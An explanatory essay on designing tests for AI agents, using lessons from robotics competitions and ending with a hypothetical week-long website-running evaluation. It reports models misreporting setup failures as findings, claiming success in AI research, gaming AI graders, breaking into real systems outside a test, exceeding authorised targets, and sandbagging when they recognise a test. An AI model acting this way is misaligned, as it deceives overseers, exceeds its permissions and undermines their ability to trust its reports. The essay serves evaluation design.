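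Tests need different rules for an agent that asks permission to delete a customer's records and one that asks how to repair the database. A person who grants permission is making a decision that should be theirs, while a person who explains the repair is doing part of the agent's job. A uniform penalty like Beijing's for remote control would treat both requests the same.

In the underground contest, 14 minutes of manual control led to eight of MARBLE's 18 points, so the amount of help is a poor guide to how much it mattered. People who test agents should log what each intervention changed as well as how long it took. They can also run the same task with and without a helper, as Robinson and colleagues did with robots.

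### Tasks the model has seen before

SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects, was for a time the usual measure of how well models write code. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

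These two faults probably made each other worse. If an automatic test accepts only solutions that resemble the original repair, a model that has memorised the repair has an advantage over one that solves the problem differently. High scores would then partly reflect memorisation, and some sound work would score low.

Robotics organisers dealt with the first fault by announcing the kind of task and hiding the details, such as the shelf arrangement or the underground layout. ARC Prize does much the same with puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its organisers report top scores only on unpublished tasks, to reduce the risk that developers have fitted their systems to them.

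Hidden tasks become less useful as a test if teams can submit entries without limit, because teams learn a little about the tasks from each score. ARC Prize's 2026 contest drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, or about 12 per team. ARC Prize ranked the finalists on a private set, so a team could not win just by adjusting its entry until the public score went up. A cap on entries, like DARPA's cap on reports in its underground competition, would also limit guessing.

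Keeping a test secret does not prevent faulty marking. To catch marking errors, someone has to try the test first, as NIST does with new equipment at competitions. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, before it was used for scoring. Programming tests also need several engineers to solve the same problem independently, to check that the automatic tests accept all the correct answers.

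### Relying on the first attempt

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to rely on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

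An error went undetected in an earlier round of the same project. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Some robots at RoCKIn failed to grasp an object and carried on as if they were holding it. An AI agent can likewise make a setup error and build a research report on it. Anyone watching could see the robot's failure, but the report can look normal, so someone has to check the raw results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The agents' best efforts achieved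 15% of the improvement from the human method, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

Many agent tests cannot detect poor recovery because the test software restarts failed attempts or the tester counts only the best of several, so an agent that never checks its work can still score well. Testers should record separately whether the agent detected the error, whether it corrected it, and who or what prompted the second attempt. Morrison and colleagues published such figures for their warehouse robot.

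Errors can take a long time to happen, so testers can also cause them. Software engineers call this fault injection. They might switch off a server, delay a reply or fill up a disk, then check whether the rest of the system keeps working. DARPA tested robots the same way, using radio outages and moving obstacles.

Those cases also suggest which faults to inject and when. Testers should keep the timing secret, because robots coped better with the outages their teams expected. A test could include a damaged backup, which an agent discovers only when it tries to restore a file, as a counterpart to an underground passage that closes behind a robot. Skynet's phantom obstacle is a reason to include some false alarms, since a test without them will favour agents that repair things too eagerly.

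### How often an agent succeeds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about one hour in March 2025. A 50% success rate is useful for tracking progress because the task length at that rate is the easiest to estimate. But someone who wants to hand over a task needs to know the length at which the model succeeds nearly every time, which may be much shorter.

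Testers who repeat a task have to decide how to combine the results. One common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A stricter measure, pass^k, requires all k to succeed. An agent with a 70% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt would score about 99% on pass@4 and 24% on pass^4.

Counting the best attempt is fair when results are easy to check and failures do no harm. A mathematician with a computer program that verifies proofs can discard three bad proofs and keep a fourth that works, but an agent that sends customers three wrong invoices cannot take them back. In the Robotics Challenge, DARPA counted the better of two runs, although it had disaster sites in mind, where there might be no second run. People who test agents should choose the measure that suits the job, and publish the result of every attempt so that readers can calculate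 the other measure.

An overall success rate also does not show how failures are distributed. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. If the episodes are independent, its true success rate on these tasks is probably between about 51% and 70%.

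A total score of 61 could come from a model that succeeds about six times in ten at each of ten tasks, and so is unreliable at all of them. The same score could come from a model that is already useful for six of the tasks because it always succeeds at them, but hardly ever succeeds at the other four. Results for each task distinguish these cases, which is one reason Amigoni and colleagues' run-by-run data from RoCKIn were more informative than the ranking.

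### Work that is hard to score

A desert race is easy to judge because a vehicle either reaches the finish or doesn't. Much of the work people want agents to do has no such clear measure of success. METR reports that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR says in the report's title that capabilities become harder to measure as they grow.

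One response is to have people compare the agent's work with a professional's, as the Remote Labor Index does. This is slow and expensive, and it leads to much lower scores than many benchmarks do. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic office tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Companies' slow adoption of new tools may partly explain this, so the muted effects don't prove that the benchmark was wrong. But in the October round of Epoch's own tasks, Hong and colleagues say that staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, even though the leading models met 65% of the criteria.

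Partial credit in RoboCup@Home let teams collect the easy points and skip the difficult parts. An AI agent with a partial score may likewise have met only the easy criteria. Epoch found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. A test can report both the partial score, which is useful to developers, and the share of work that a client would accept unchanged.

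Using another model as the judge is cheaper, but agents can learn to get high scores from it without doing the task well. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on other users' reports. Hong also found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which is a separate reason not to use them as the only judges.

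Human judges may also struggle to ignore what they are told to ignore, such as individual skill in RoboCup's drop-in soccer games. Judges of an agent's work should not know which system or person produced it, and some of the samples should come from a professional. If the judges often reject the professional's work, the standard is wrong or the instructions are unclear.

### Keeping a test within its limits

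In several cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models broke into real systems outside the test. DARPA's chase vehicles guarded against mistakes like this because they did not depend on a car's software working or on the course barriers being in the right place.

An agent test needs the same independence, so the stop control should run on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. It should cut off network access as well as stop the agent's own program, because that program may have started others. A person cannot read thousands of actions an hour, so part of the control has to be automatic. The simplest rule is to stop the run whenever the agent tries to contact an address not on an approved list.

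Testers can also measure whether an agent stays within its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model exceeds them when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without OpenAI's product safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement on this test, but, as with a robot's clean runs, how low a failure rate it establishes depends on the number of cases.

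### An example: running a small website for a week

The following test combines these rules. An agent takes over a booking site for a chain of music practice rooms and runs it for seven days. Programs simulate customers who reserve rooms, pay and complain. A simulated owner sends 20 requests over the week, such as to add a student discount or find out why some customers received two receipts.

The organisers build ten secret versions of the site, each with its own programming language, database, existing bugs and requests from the owner. Developers receive two other versions for practice. Before the test, two professional engineers each run every version for a week to confirm that it is manageable and that the automatic checks accept different correct solutions. Afterwards, the organisers publish eight versions and keep two to reuse in the next round, which lets them compare results across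 years. RoboCup@Home could not do this because its tests kept changing.

Each model runs in a standard harness, and developers may also enter their own harnesses. Results from the standard and developer harnesses appear in separate tables, each with the cost of computing and a description of the preparation.

**Human help.** The agent can hire a duty engineer for $2 a minute, with a five-minute minimum. The engineer may answer questions or make repairs, and a log records what the agent was doing, what it asked and what changed as a result. Asking permission for an irreversible action, such as deleting an account, is free, so that the agent has no reason to avoid it. The engineer answers these requests only with yes or no, because an explanation would give the agent free advice.

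**Injected faults.** Six things go wrong at secret times during the week.

| Fault | A good response |
|---|---|
| Old log files fill the disk | Free up space without deleting bookings |
| An update breaks the payment page | Return to the previous version, then look for the cause |
| The owner deletes a day's bookings by mistake, and the latest backup is damaged | Detect the damage and combine an older backup with the payment records |
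| An outside map service stops answering for three hours | Keep bookings working without the map |
| The agent's program restarts and its working memory is lost | Continue from its saved notes and check which jobs are unfinished |
| A monitor reports that the site is down when it is not | Check the site and leave it alone |

The organisers charge for damage at $1 for every minute the site is offline, $50 for each lost booking and $5 for each wrong message to a customer. If the agent exposes customers' personal data, tampers with the log or contacts a system outside the test, the run ends and counts as a failure, even if it was going well.

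Either the organisers' staff or an automatic monitor can use a stop control to freeze the agent and the site together. The organisers test this control before each run. Whenever it freezes a run, the software saves a complete copy of both the agent and the site, because pauses in the Urban Challenge sometimes changed what a car did next. The organisers also pause every run once, for half an hour on a random day, to see whether the agent can resume its work.

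Each agent runs every version three times with the duty engineer available and three times without, for a total of 60 runs. A week is acceptable if the site is online at least 99% of the time, the agent completes at least 18 of the 20 requests correctly, and no violation ends the run.

Running each version three times helps to distinguish a difficult version from an erratic agent. An agent that fails all three runs on one version probably lacks some ability, while one that fails once on each of three versions is more likely to be inconsistent. However, repeated runs provide less information than runs on new versions. If the correlation between runs on the same version is 0.3, the 30 runs in each condition are about as informative as 19 independent ones.

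The results might look like this. **All figures in this table are invented.**

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable weeks with the engineer available | 24 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Acceptable weeks without the engineer | 21 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Versions with three acceptable weeks out of three, without the engineer | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Real faults repaired without the engineer | 123 of 150 | 84 of 150 |
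| False alarms that led to a needless repair, without the engineer | 6 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Engineer's time per week, when available | 14 min | 95 min |
| Damage charges per week, with the engineer available | $60 | $15 |
| Computing cost per week | $310 | $120 |

Agent B looks slightly better in the first row, but a difference of two weeks could easily be luck. The second row shows that B depends heavily on the engineer, and that gap is probably too large to be luck. Agent A is more independent but also more likely to repair something that was working.

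Which agent costs less depends on the price of the engineer's time. At $2 a minute, a week costs $398 with A and $325 with B. Above about $2.90 a minute, A is cheaper. If organisers published only the total, their choice of price would decide the winner, as the Beijing organisers' choice of factor for remote control did. Because the table lists the minutes, readers can apply their own price.

This test would still leave out a lot, including how an agent handles a large company's site, a year of gradual decay, or an owner who changes their mind in a meeting. The engineers who try out each version would also cost more than the computing.

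### Where software differs from robots

Robots compete only once or twice because each run occupies a course, a crew and a machine that may break. Software agents can be tested many more times. At Agent A's invented price, all 60 runs would cost $18,600, about what ARC Prize paid for one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra with the adapter. The organisers could also complete all 60 in the same week, starting each run with an identical copy of the agent. A fresh copy has no memory of the previous run, unlike the operators in Robinson and colleagues' experiment. The duty engineer would remember earlier runs, so different engineers should cover different runs of the same version.

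Researchers can also use copies to investigate failures. They can restore the saved state from just before an agent deleted the wrong file, change one thing, such as the wording of an error message, and run the next ten minutes a hundred times. After a robot falls, its team has a log and a video but cannot put the robot, the floor and the operator back exactly as they were.

Because tests of software agents are easy to repeat, developers can run one privately many times and announce the best result. The organisers therefore have to decide the number of runs in advance and count all of them. NIST's practice of recording how many trials a robot needed would also help. Copies of an agent share its faults, so many can fail at once, and a test at one site at a time cannot detect that problem. If a thousand businesses use the same agent and it mishandles a certain software update, all thousand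 may fail on the same morning and request help at once, as Waymo's cars did when the traffic lights went out.

Physical courses also had difficulties that nobody had designed, such as dust, a longer drill bit or light from the convention hall's ceiling. A simulated website contains only the problems its builders put in, whether deliberately or through bugs. One way around this is to use real work, as Epoch does with work from its own offices, but real work is harder to standardise and may contain private information.

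Test tasks are also harder to keep secret. DARPA could keep teams off a course, but testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to the company's computers. Contest entries like Frieder's ran without internet access, which protects the tasks much better. But requiring models to run offline excludes any whose developer will not hand over a copy, including the strongest ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

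Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test. A robot's balance software responds to the floor under its feet in the same way whether or not it is in a DARPA competition. A language model has learned from text that includes many descriptions of tests, so invented company names or an overly convenient password may reveal that it is being tested. It might then behave more carefully than in ordinary use. It might also do worse on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Mowshowitz lists it among the worries about GPT-6.2 Astra.

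Secret variants do not solve this problem, because an agent can still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. If GPT-6 Astra had recognised OpenAI's evaluation, its 0% would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves at work. Researchers can run the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They can also compare test results with logs from real use. If an agent exceeds its permissions in one real job out of 200 but never in 1,000 test runs, the test probably leaves out an important feature of real use.
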